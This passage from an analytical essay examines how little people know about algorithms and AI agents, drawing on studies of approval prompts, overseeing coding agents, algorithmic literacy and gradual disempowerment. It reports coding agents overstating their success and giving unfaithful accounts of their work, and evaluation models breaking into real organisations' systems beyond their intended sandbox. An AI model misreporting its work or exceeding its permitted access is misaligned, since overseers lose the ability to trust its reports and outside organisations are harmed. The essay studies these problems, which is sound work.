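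The researchers separately examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. In one case, an agent said its repair ensured that the tables in a database would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent discovered only then that its repair had discarded every instruction for creating the tables. Resolving such problems took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's working time.

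That user found out because the failure was visible. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of the misalignment episodes that other researchers found in 20,574 coding sessions. Those researchers looked for reporting problems that developers had objected to, so their figure doesn't measure how many false reports users believed.

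### How often users approve an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of the agent's approval prompts, compared with 93% in the company's earlier post. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests they approve. Suppose 30 of an agent's 1,000 requests are bad. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 97%. Someone who rejects 30 at random also approves 97%, but on average stops only about one of the bad requests (30 × 30 ÷ 1,000 = 0.9).

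Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study to find out how many bad requests people catch. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

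The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a programmer guarding her company's database would probably do better. The decline over a session is also hard to interpret, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. And Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its own checker. Still, the experiment is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate.

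By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let certain commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic puts the share who allowed any command at 5%, and the share with rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing anything written in the programming language Python, at 43%. A user may think she has approved one tool when she has approved almost everything the agent could do with it. The settings don't show whether users understood what they had allowed.

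On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode the checker, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. When the checker blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. Users may know less about what the agent does but be safer. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, though, and a model graded the harm, so the checker may not explain the whole difference.

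### Neglect or monitoring

People who let an agent run without approval prompts may have stopped paying attention, or they may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when necessary. Anthropic published a study of agent autonomy in February, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. In the study, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it proceed without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

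Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight and that the interruptions indicate "some form of active monitoring".

That is plausible, but part of the rise may come from the change of method. A user who receives a prompt can stop the agent by refusing, whereas one who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt. If sessions of both kinds have similar numbers of turns, this could explain the whole rise only if users interrupted about 1% of turns in sessions with prompts and 21% in sessions without them:

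**New users: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%**

**Experienced users: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%**

Such a large gap probably has more than one cause. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, as Anthropic points out. They may also have been different from other users to begin with. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

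An interruption also doesn't always show that the user was following the agent's work. Anthropic had its Claude model classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, which suggests that they knew what the agent was doing. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user could notice a slow agent without reading anything.

Users who monitor an agent closely and users who neglect it can have the same interruption rate. Suppose two programmers each let an agent run for 100 turns, and it makes a serious mistake in ten of them. Both programmers interrupt nine turns, a rate of 9%. One follows the work and stops the agent in seven of the ten bad turns. The other interrupts whenever she gets impatient, and one of her interruptions happens to fall in a bad turn. The first catches 70% of the mistakes and the second 10%, about what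 she would catch by interrupting at random.

To tell them apart, researchers need to know which turns went wrong and whether the user stepped in soon afterward. They could also plant harmless errors, record whether people open the log, and ask users what the agent has just done before letting them look.

### Tests of what programmers notice and understand

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic programming skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the error in 28 of the 71 usable attempts at these two tasks (39%).

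In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the required check, but often the extra work couldn't have revealed the error. In a billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the error but didn't recognise it.

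Participants left the error in place in 43 tasks, and in 34 of these (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those with stronger programming skills fixed more errors, but those with more experience of AI agents did no better. This is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's experienced users catch more mistakes just because they have used agents for longer. The 39% figure depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

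*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested what 54 computer science students remembered about code they had produced with AI. The students built a simple game as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their files, while others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students didn't know that they would then have to answer questions about their code from memory, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a particular piece changed.

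The agent's users built a more accurate game but scored much lower on the test. Those who let the agent's edits through automatically averaged 0.615 out of 1, compared with 0.777 for those who accepted changes file by file. The groups had only six and seven people, and the careful reviewers had done better on a quiz before the experiment, so reviewing may not have caused the difference. The agent's users recognised that they understood their code less well but still preferred the agent.

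The effect is smaller when people use a chatbot to generate code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, planted errors in code that 35 participants had produced earlier in the session. On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated with the chatbot, and finished the search 20% faster. The chatbot didn't act on its own, so this is only indirect evidence about agents.

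These experiments measure whether people understand the result of an agent's work. A shop owner could understand her new checkout page without knowing that the agent had also deleted an old file or sent data to an outside service. No published study seems to have asked users to list the actions an agent took in their everyday work and compared their answers with the agent's log.

### A developer that didn't know what its agents had done

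Anthropic knows far more about its agents than an ordinary user could, but it too has missed important actions. The company regularly tests how well its models can attack computer systems, in exercises with targets that are supposed to be fictional. In some of these exercises, an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and several models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and believed this itself.

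Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company discovered the incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI, a competitor, disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs, and the next day it identified the three incidents, the earliest from April. Neither Anthropic nor its partner had known about the open connection. Of the three organisations affected, the two that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

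That search missed some records. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. In September, Anthropic reported that it had since widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic had logs of these actions all along, but it had assumed that the tests were isolated, and the first three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs. It learned of the problem by hearing about somebody else's case, which is also how many people learn about algorithms. It has acknowledged that monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

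Anthropic also had to correct its explanation of why the models attacked real systems. In July, it said the models had believed these systems were part of the exercise, as their written reasoning often stated. By September, it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. The company wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what a model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". A user who accepts an agent's summary of its own work takes a similar risk, usually with less time and expertise than Anthropic to check the summary.

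### What the general public knows

Findings about programmers may not apply to other people. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because a programmer can read the log and test the code. A person who asks an agent to compare insurance policies may need to know as much about insurance as the agent does to spot a mistake. Some everyday tasks are easier to check, such as booking a hotel room, where the dates, address and price all appear in one confirmation email.

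A little evidence comes from web tasks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on pages designed to manipulate users, for example into buying extras. Supervision helped people avoid the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they tended to watch the agent's path and pay less attention to the rest of the page. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

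National surveys don't yet cover AI agents. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans about chatbots, but using a chatbot to look something up isn't the same as letting an agent act. Their survey does suggest that people can be unsure about even visible AI features, since 10% didn't know whether they had ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

No published survey or experiment seems to have measured what ordinary users know about three less visible features:

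- *Memory* lets an assistant store facts from one conversation and use them in another. Someone who once mentioned a bad knee might later see only ground-floor hotel rooms and not know why.
- *Default settings* determine what an agent may do without asking. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, not just its coding tool. How many users know which mode they are in is unknown.
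- *Purchases* leave a receipt, which shows what the agent bought and for how much, but not the options it rejected or why.

An approval prompt before a purchase may not tell users enough about what an agent has done for them. In the web study, an agent asked for confirmation before placing an order, but participants were frustrated that it had already chosen between several suitable options without consulting them.

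## Whether knowing about an algorithm gives people control over it

A user who reads an approval prompt can refuse the action, so knowing about it gives her some control. Few other algorithmic decisions come with such a prompt. People who want to teach the public about algorithms usually assume a longer series of steps: a person learns that software makes a decision, understands roughly how, wants something to change, finds an option that would change it, uses that option and gets the result she wanted. Gagrčin and colleagues describe literate users as having the skills to reduce the risks of media and make the most of its opportunities.

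The steps between knowing about an algorithm and controlling it can together stop most people, even if each step stops only a minority. Suppose that 1,000 people know that software filters their feeds, and that 70% of those remaining get past each of the next five steps. Only 168 end up with the feed they wanted (1,000 × 0.7⁵). If a perfect lesson got all 1,000 past one of those steps, understanding the algorithm, the number would rise to just 240. People can also skip steps. In the Illinois study, most of the Facebook users who didn't know about the filter had still adjusted their feeds.

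### Understanding, and wanting something to change

Few Americans say that AI has been used in their health care and feel they understand well how it was used. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Only 16% said that a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, while 37% said none had and 46% weren't sure. About one in five of the 16%, or roughly 3.5% of all adults, rated themselves as understanding very or extremely well how the provider had used it.

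Someone who understands an algorithm may be happy with it. In a survey of 1,000 German internet users for BVDW (2025), an association of digital businesses, 67% found personalisation appropriate. By contrast, *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens*, published in 2024 by the campaign group People v. Big Tech, reports that 61% wanted feeds based on behavioural profiling turned off. Each result suits its sponsor, but both could be accurate, because people can like relevant recommendations and dislike the profiling behind them.

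Fewer people say they would opt out of personalised recommendations themselves. *Contesting personalized recommender systems*, a survey of 6,217 people in six countries, found that about 20% would. People's intention to contest these systems was linked to their awareness of them, their attitudes and their privacy concerns. This fits the assumption that awareness leads people to act, although people who already dislike personalisation may take more trouble to learn about it.

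### Knowing more and doing less

One survey suggests that knowledge can go with less action. In *When knowing more means doing less*, Chung (2025) surveyed 348 Americans aged 18 to 25 and measured their knowledge with the AMCA scale, plus extra items on the motives behind algorithms. Those who scored higher had less confidence that social media content was accurate and balanced (a correlation of −.40) and thought it showed them a narrower range of views (−.20). They were also less likely to say they would act against misinformation, for example by posting a correction or reporting it (−.23). This last link is modest, since someone one standard deviation above average in knowledge would score about a quarter of a point lower on the five-point intentions scale.

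The evidence linking knowledge of algorithms to seeking out other views is weaker. The simple correlation was −.08, too small to distinguish from zero, and an ordinary regression showed no clear link. A negative link appeared only in a structural equation model, which estimates several relationships at once and allows for measurement error. In that model, people who knew more thought their feeds were narrower, and people who thought so were less inclined to look for other views. Chung treats this model as the main result but calls the analysis exploratory.

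Each person answered this cross-sectional survey only once, so it can't show whether learning about algorithms made anyone less willing to act. The effect could run the other way, for instance if people whose corrections went unnoticed then began to wonder how the feed worked. Frequent social media use could also explain the link, since frequent users in the sample knew less about algorithms and may also be readier to argue with strangers online. A tendency to agree with survey statements, which inflates AMCA scores, is an unlikely explanation because it would have raised the intention scores too.

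The questions about other views were also about what people do on social media. A woman who learns that her feed is narrow might buy a newspaper instead. She would be using her knowledge well, but the survey could count her as disengaged.

Other surveys don't show that more aware users generally withdraw from social media. Pierre and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2025), in *How Algorithmic Awareness Predicts Passive and Active Social Media Content Engagement Behavior*, surveyed 990 US adults and found that greater awareness predicted more passive engagement, which usually means reading and watching. Passive engagement in turn predicted active engagement. However, greater engagement doesn't show that users have more control over the algorithm.

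Ren and Jiang (2026) came closer to measuring control in *The impact of social media usage on algorithmic literacy among Chinese adults*. In their online convenience sample of 951 adults, those with greater awareness did more to counteract algorithmic filtering. In *Unpacking the Relationship Between Algorithmic Literacy and Misinformation*, Correa, Valenzuela and colleagues (2026) used two probability samples in Chile, totaling 3,465 people. Algorithm literacy was more closely tied to what people knew and noticed, including how much misinformation they thought they saw, than to whether they shared misinformation. Awareness therefore seems to change what people notice more reliably than what they do.

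Most of these studies rely on people's general accounts of themselves. *Being literate, behaving literate?* (2026) uses focus groups, a mobile diary study and a representative survey to examine the link between literacy and behaviour among German adolescents. Diaries suit this question better than a single questionnaire because a teenager can record what she did about a video that evening instead of predicting what she would do. Interviews can also reveal tactics that a fixed list of actions would miss. A researcher quoted by Wesleyan University (2026) found that young people deliberately ignored content they didn't want and were "targeting the algorithm in response" to its targeting of them.

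### Digital resignation

The communication researchers Nora Draper and Joseph Turow call it digital resignation when people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They argue that companies encourage this feeling, for example by writing privacy policies so vague that reading them seems pointless. On this view, someone who clicks "accept" on every website may care a lot about her privacy but have concluded that objecting is a waste of time. Chung suggests that a similar "algorithmic cynicism" could explain why knowledgeable young people intend to do less, but Chung did not measure it.

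According to a German study by pollytix (2026), most social media users are well aware of the risks, yet many use the platforms intensively. Some may be resigned to the risks, while others may think the benefits outweigh them. Because both groups can behave the same way, researchers can only tell them apart by asking people how much control they want and how much they think they have.

Pew asked US adults how much say they had over whether a health care provider used AI, and whether they wanted more. Fifty-three per cent felt they had little or no say, 33% felt they had at least some, and 14% weren't sure. Sixty-three per cent wanted more say, and 21% were comfortable with what they had. The published figures don't show how far these groups overlap, but the share of adults who felt they had little or no say and also wanted more must be between 16% (53 + 63 − 100) and 53%.

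These answers measure how much control people feel they have, which may differ from how much they actually have. Sixty per cent of White adults felt they had little or no say, compared with 40% to 43% of Hispanic, Asian and Black adults. White patients are unlikely to have less influence over their doctors than other patients do, so the answers probably also depend on how much say people expect to have.

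Some people who feel powerless resist rather than resign themselves. Leibniz-HBI's *Algorithmic competence of young people on TikTok* describes users who resisted, for example by deleting the app, because they were uncomfortable with the algorithm's control or with the time they spent on TikTok. Everyone can find the option to delete an app, but using it means giving up the whole service to escape one part of it.

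### Feeds without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) offers a less drastic option. The European Commission explains that very large platforms must let users turn off personalised content, and the law requires them to make that choice directly and easily accessible.

For a time, Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram could find and select a feed without profiling but could not keep it, because the app returned them to the profiled feed when they reopened it or moved to another section. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) recounts the case that the digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta over this. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep users' choices and make the option easier to find. Meta changed the apps for most Dutch users in January 2026. According to Bits of Freedom (2026), Meta no longer disputed on appeal that it had broken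 the law. It lost the appeal in March and has since gone to the Dutch Supreme Court on procedural grounds.

EDRi (2026), a European association of digital rights groups, filed a complaint that YouTube also makes its version of the option counter-intuitive and hard to reach. The German consumer federation vzbv found that platforms make personalised recommendations difficult to switch off.

Nobody seems to have published how many Europeans choose a feed without profiling. The European Commission didn't appear to know in August 2025, when it invited bids for research partly on how often users switch to one. The nearest figure is the 20% of survey respondents who said they would opt out, but they may not have done so, and Germany was the only EU country surveyed. German respondents were particularly inclined to contest personalised recommendations.

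Actual uptake is probably lower where the option is hard to find. Das NETTZ (2025), a German organisation that works against online hate, tested another DSA right, a special channel for reporting illegal content. It randomly assigned people to simulated versions of the platforms' reporting systems. Only 11% used the channel on X, 9% on Meta's platforms and 2% on TikTok. Because the assignment was random, TikTok's low figure probably reflects its design more than its users. In interviews, people said the channel was hard to find.

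Meta may already have the data for a similar test of feeds. It kept about 4% of users on the old interface until at least mid-March, citing technical problems. If it chose them roughly at random, comparing the share of each group that used the feed without profiling would show how much the easier design mattered.

### Choices that people can't miss

People make more use of choices that appear in front of them. According to figures from the EU's statistical office reproduced by BCCCI, 58.8% of EU internet users said in 2025 that they had refused to let a company use their personal data for advertising, up 4.5 percentage points from 2023. European websites commonly ask for this permission when people arrive, so visitors learn about the practice and can refuse it at the same time. However, the figure includes anyone who refused even once, and those people may have accepted elsewhere.

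Awareness can also help when people see exactly what an algorithm has done. Most of the FeedVis users who answered the follow-up said they had begun trying to influence their feeds. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave 20 young Americans direct control over a feed. They had said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with poor sources in a mock feed. The researchers found this gap in 34 of the 38 people they checked. When the participants built a feed for an invented person, they chose better sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed to maximise engagement. Choosing for somebody else may be easier than resisting temptation, but the participants could act on their values when they had a suitable tool.

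Even people who find a setting may not finish changing it. WIK's *Consumer experiences with DSA-related settings and handling problematic content*, based on 3,252 people in Germany, reports that many users stop partway when they expect far-reaching consequences. They might reasonably fear losing something they value, since the Amsterdam court accepted that users who chose the feed without profiling lost some of the app's functions.

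A default setting applies without people having to choose it. Fortune (2026) reports that very few teenagers used Instagram's "take a break" reminder when it was optional, and that Meta has turned it on by default for teenagers since it launched separate teen accounts in 2024. The default reaches teenagers who have never heard of the reminder, but it also means that Meta decides what they need.

### The case for leaving it to specialists

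If defaults can protect people who know nothing about them, perhaps individuals don't need to know about algorithms at all. Patients don't check how radiologists read their scans, and bank customers don't inspect their bank's loans. Both rely on licences, inspections and courts. Following every algorithmic decision would also take too much time, since someone who encountered 100 a day and spent 30 seconds on each would need 50 minutes a day.

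Specialists can also find what no individual could see. Researchers had to pool drivers' records to show how Uber's share of fares had changed, and lawyers, journalists and charities uncovered much of what the public knows about welfare algorithms. Regulators can examine a company's design decisions directly. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) describes an investigation into features such as autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. If TikTok has to change them, users who have never thought about the algorithm will benefit too, just as the Amsterdam ruling changed the apps for Dutch users who had never heard of the case.

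Resignation strengthens this argument. If people lack good options, telling them more about an algorithm may only worry them, and it can make the problem look like their own failure to adjust their settings.

### Why specialists still need complaints

People who trust doctors and banks still know some things for themselves. A patient knows that she had a scan and whether she still feels ill, and a bank customer gets a statement and can report a payment she doesn't recognise. People can also trust a professional and still want to be told what is being done. In the Pew survey, 72% said it was extremely or very important for their healthcare provider to tell them about the use of AI in their care.

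The Dutch consumer regulator, ACM, says in *Many users are unfamiliar with their rights on online platforms* that reports from users help it supervise platforms, but that many people with problems don't know they can make one. CEDMO, a media research centre, found that on average only about a fifth of people in nine European countries were aware of the EU's Digital Services Act. People who have never heard of the law can still complain, but they are less likely to know that a platform has broken a rule or whom to tell.

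People mostly complain about decisions they can see, such as a locked account, and don't notice when a ranking system moves their posts down. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur (2026) received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, mainly about platforms restricting accounts or content without adequate reasons, the handling of content that users wanted removed or kept, and awkward reporting systems.

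A Dutch survey suggests that complaints can be a poor measure of people's experience. The regulator ACM surveyed 1,816 platform users for *Consumenten en de Digital Services Act* (2025). Of these, 29% felt that a platform had misled them into certain choices, for example through algorithms that decide what they see, and 18% had seen recommendations or rankings without knowing the basis for them. ACM adds that others may have been misled without noticing.

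The most common problem was reaching only a chatbot or other automated system when trying to contact a platform. This had bothered 266 respondents a lot, while the four blocking problems that users found most annoying had together bothered at most 175. Yet about 26% of the reports ACM received in 2024 concerned blocked accounts, and only 9% concerned ways to contact platforms. A blocked account may do more damage. But only 23% of respondents knew that platforms are not allowed to offer only an automated contact system, so many probably didn't realise they had anything to report.

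Regulators can do some of this work without complaints. Auditors in New York found likely violations of the city's hiring law by examining companies themselves, and the DSA requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits. But regulators can't examine everything, and complaints help them decide where to look. To make a useful complaint, a person needs to know that software made or shaped a decision about her (level three) and where to complain (part of level five). She doesn't need to understand the model, because specialists can investigate it.

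General information campaigns may not easily supply even that. Only 30% of the Dutch respondents wanted more information about their rights or platforms' duties. Among the 433 who wanted little or none, about a third said they had no time to look into it, and about a third said such problems didn't affect them. Some of those who said they were unaffected were surely right, but someone affected by an algorithm without knowing it would give the same answer.

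## Whether ignorance today predicts ignorance of what people hand to AI

Many people don't know when software has made a decision about them, so it seems natural to expect that they will know little about what AI agents do in their names. Written out in steps, the forecast looks like this:

1. People are largely unaware of the algorithmic decisions that software makes for them and about them today.
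2. Three conditions keep them unaware: they see one result and none of the alternatives, firms gain little by telling them more, and they have little time to look.
3. The same conditions will hold when people delegate to AI agents.
4. Agents have no new features that will make up for this.
5. Therefore, people will be largely unaware of what they hand to AI.

Premise 1 is too broad. Most US adults surveyed in 2020 knew that an algorithm picks stories for Facebook users, but most of those surveyed in 2022 had heard nothing about employers using AI in hiring. Someone who starts an AI agent is also higher on the five levels than either group, because she knows it is working on her task. So the forecast is plausible for her only if it is about the agent's individual actions, what they are based on and what effects they have.

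The prediction is more plausible for people who deal with somebody else's agent. A landlord who receives a message about an appointment may not know that software wrote it, much as a job applicant may not know that an employer's software ranked their CV.

Premise 2 has better support, because people have often learned more when one of the conditions changed. Facebook users who saw their unfiltered posts next to their feed discovered what they had been missing. Borrowers in the US who are refused a loan learn some of the reasons because lenders have to state them. But awareness also depends on other factors, such as education and how many things people use a service for, so removing these three conditions wouldn't make everyone aware.

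### Why the same conditions may persist

The options an agent rejects are usually as hard to see as the posts a feed leaves out. The rejected options would be easier to reveal, because the agent could save a list of them, but somebody would have to build that feature and the user would have to look at the list.

A company that sells agents has more reason to keep its customers informed than an employer has to inform rejected applicants, because dissatisfied customers can cancel. But customers may be satisfied without being well informed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people prefer fluent, agreeable and confident answers even when these make them less sceptical. Training an agent on users' ratings could therefore reward it for making users worse at supervising it. The paper recommends checking ratings against an independent measure of how well people oversee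 the agent.

Some evidence supports this concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. But the potential for such harm had increased over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. The study covered conversations rather than tasks that an agent carried out, so it provides only indirect evidence about delegation.

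### Four hundred actions a day

The shortage of time is likely to get worse, because an agent can take more actions while its user has no more hours to check them. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and its user needs 10 seconds to check each one, checking them all would take about 67 minutes a day.

Suppose also that she wouldn't have wanted ten of the 400. If she checks a random 5%, or 20 actions, she spends only 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Each unwanted action has a 95% chance of escaping her, so the chance that she sees at least one of the ten is about:

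**1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%**

On average, she will see one unwanted action every two days, while the agent takes twenty in that time. She also has to recognise it as unwanted, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If she recognises half of the unwanted actions she sees, her chance of catching at least one in a day falls to 22%. Ten seconds is also too short to check a contract or a page of code.

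Random checks are better at catching faults that recur. If the agent takes ten unwanted actions every day, she has a 92% chance of seeing at least one within five days, but only a 5% chance of seeing an unwanted payment that happens only once. She could protect herself better by checking the actions that are hard to undo. If 40 of the 400 actions are payments, deletions or messages to other people, she can look at all of them in under seven minutes, provided the software sorts them correctly.

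If the agent takes 4,000 actions a day, 100 of them unwanted, and she still checks 20 at random, her chance of seeing at least one unwanted action is about 40%, as before. But she will miss at least 80 of them, and usually 99 or all 100. By checking for a few minutes a day, she can therefore learn roughly how reliable her agent is, but as it takes more actions, she will know about a smaller share of them.

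AI companies already face this problem. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), their staff review only a small part of their agents' work, usually after other agents have reviewed it. When there is too much to review, staff either approve work without proper checks or hand the reviewing to more agents. The paper warns that once agents set research priorities as well as carry them out, staff may no longer know which goals the agents are pursuing or why.

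More approval prompts won't necessarily help. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if an agent asks too often, people may start approving by habit, and they suggest making some approvals take more thought. They also want to avoid putting a person in the process merely to take the blame. A user who has clicked "approve" 400 times could easily end up formally responsible for actions she never understood.

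### What is different about agents

Premise 4 is the weakest because agents have features that could make up for these conditions. Unlike a job applicant, who can't choose the employer's software, a user can choose her agent, read reviews of it and switch to another, which gives her some power over the company. But she will find it easier to compare agents on speed and price than on what they leave out of their summaries, unless independent testers compare those omissions for her.

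*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgments of 272 experts, includes one comment on this point. The expert expected measures such as choice screens to reduce harm but leave large gaps "when users still delegate poorly", and put the chance of a catastrophic loss of human agency at 10% if things continue as they are and 5% with such measures. These figures are one person's guess, but the comment is a useful reminder that choosing an agent and supervising it are different skills.

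A user can also ask an agent what it did, which nobody could ever do with a Facebook feed. Asking whether the agent wrote to anyone outside her company could save her an hour of reading its log. The ability to ask is probably the best reason to doubt the forecast, but the answers have to be accurate, and coding agents' reports often contain unfaithful claims. An answer that links to the relevant log entries would be easier to trust, because she could check them herself.

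Public awareness can also grow quickly. Gottfried and colleagues give the results of five Pew surveys that asked US adults how much they had heard or read about AI:

| Survey | A lot | A little | Nothing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | 59% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 33% | 56% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 40% | 53% | 6% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 5% |
| February 2026 | 48% | 48% | 3% |

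Until 2025, the question began with a sentence explaining that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do". Pew dropped this sentence in 2026, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. But the share who had heard a lot had already risen by 21 percentage points in two and a half years under the old wording. Awareness of algorithms in Norway also grew quickly between 2016 and 2018.

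Having heard of AI is level one at best, because the AI a person has heard of may not be the kind that affects her. Gottfried and colleagues report that when Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% of people mentioned chatbots and fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents. People know about more than the first type they think of, but someone who says she has heard "a lot" about AI may mainly have heard about chatbots, and she might not know what her own agent has done.

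The UK government's science and technology department, DSIT (2026), surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 97% were at least aware of AI. In another UK survey about a year earlier, only 18% had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for benefits. In the DSIT survey, 84% of people aged 16 to 19 said they knew a lot or a fair amount about AI, compared with 9% of those aged 85 or over. Nineteen per cent of adults had recently used workplace AI that can act on its own, but this doesn't show that they knew what it had done.

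### Losing influence without a hostile AI

The forecast concerns what individual users know. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a related argument about whole societies. Its premise is that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI does more of the work, institutions will need people less. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. People could then lose influence in the economy, politics and culture at the same time, and each loss would make the others harder to resist.

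This can happen without any AI seeking power. The conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, attributes the loss mainly to machines becoming more competitive than people at almost everything, including decision-making and companionship. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with the argument, adds in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people will hand over power voluntarily, because those who hand over more will outcompete the rest.

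If this is right, people may not notice the loss, because they often become aware of an algorithm when it fails. Councils that let software draft their budgets may get better budgets, and then nobody has an obvious reason to look into the handover. Fewer people also know how a budget gets made, and people with that knowledge are the most likely to notice if something later goes wrong.

Competition could leave people too little time to stay informed. One participant in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that takes hours or weeks to let people reach an informed decision won't survive. The user who spends 67 minutes a day checking her agent has the same problem on a small scale if her competitors don't check theirs.

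Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. They assume that societies won't reflect on what is happening to them. He finds this implausible because people have responded to earlier technologies by interpreting events, organising and fighting back.

The history of algorithmic decisions partly supports him. Societies do respond, but only after somebody notices. Instacart ended its price tests within months of the shoppers' comparison, whereas the official findings on the Dutch tax authority's risk model took seven years.

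Whether such a delay matters depends on whether people can still reverse the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic way to get it back, so dependence on AI, or even a temporary loss of control, isn't enough. By that standard, a user who knows little about her agent but can switch it off is in a much better position than one who understands it well but can't run her business without it.

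The AI researcher Tom Davidson makes a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the most convincing versions of the argument either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. If alignment succeeds, he argues, political leaders and company owners will have truthful AI assistants to warn them that they are about to lose control, and they will have strong reason to act. He also expects people to understand a slow problem better as it develops. He can imagine everyone losing power despite technical alignment, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

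This objection applies more to leaders than to ordinary users. Even if a few well-informed people keep control, the forecast could still be true for everyone else.

Another objection is that people who delegate can do well without knowing what is done for them. In discussion of the paper, one author said he knew very little about what the companies he owned shares in were doing. A critic replied that companies still largely serve their shareholders, who are usually happy with the arrangement. But shareholders can rely on auditors, courts and a share price that other people watch closely. Users of AI agents don't yet have many such protections, so the comparison supports building similar institutions more than it supports assuming that ignorance is harmless.

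### Whether an aligned agent would keep its principal informed

An intent-aligned agent tries to do what its principal wants, and most principals presumably want to know about anything important, so it wouldn't overstate its success or hide a mistake. If companies could reliably build such agents, the inaccurate reports that make today's agents hard to supervise should become much rarer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* rejects the stronger claim that alignment will make human oversight unnecessary, partly because an agent that serves people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail, however good it is. Even a single user with a well-meaning agent could remain ignorant in three ways.

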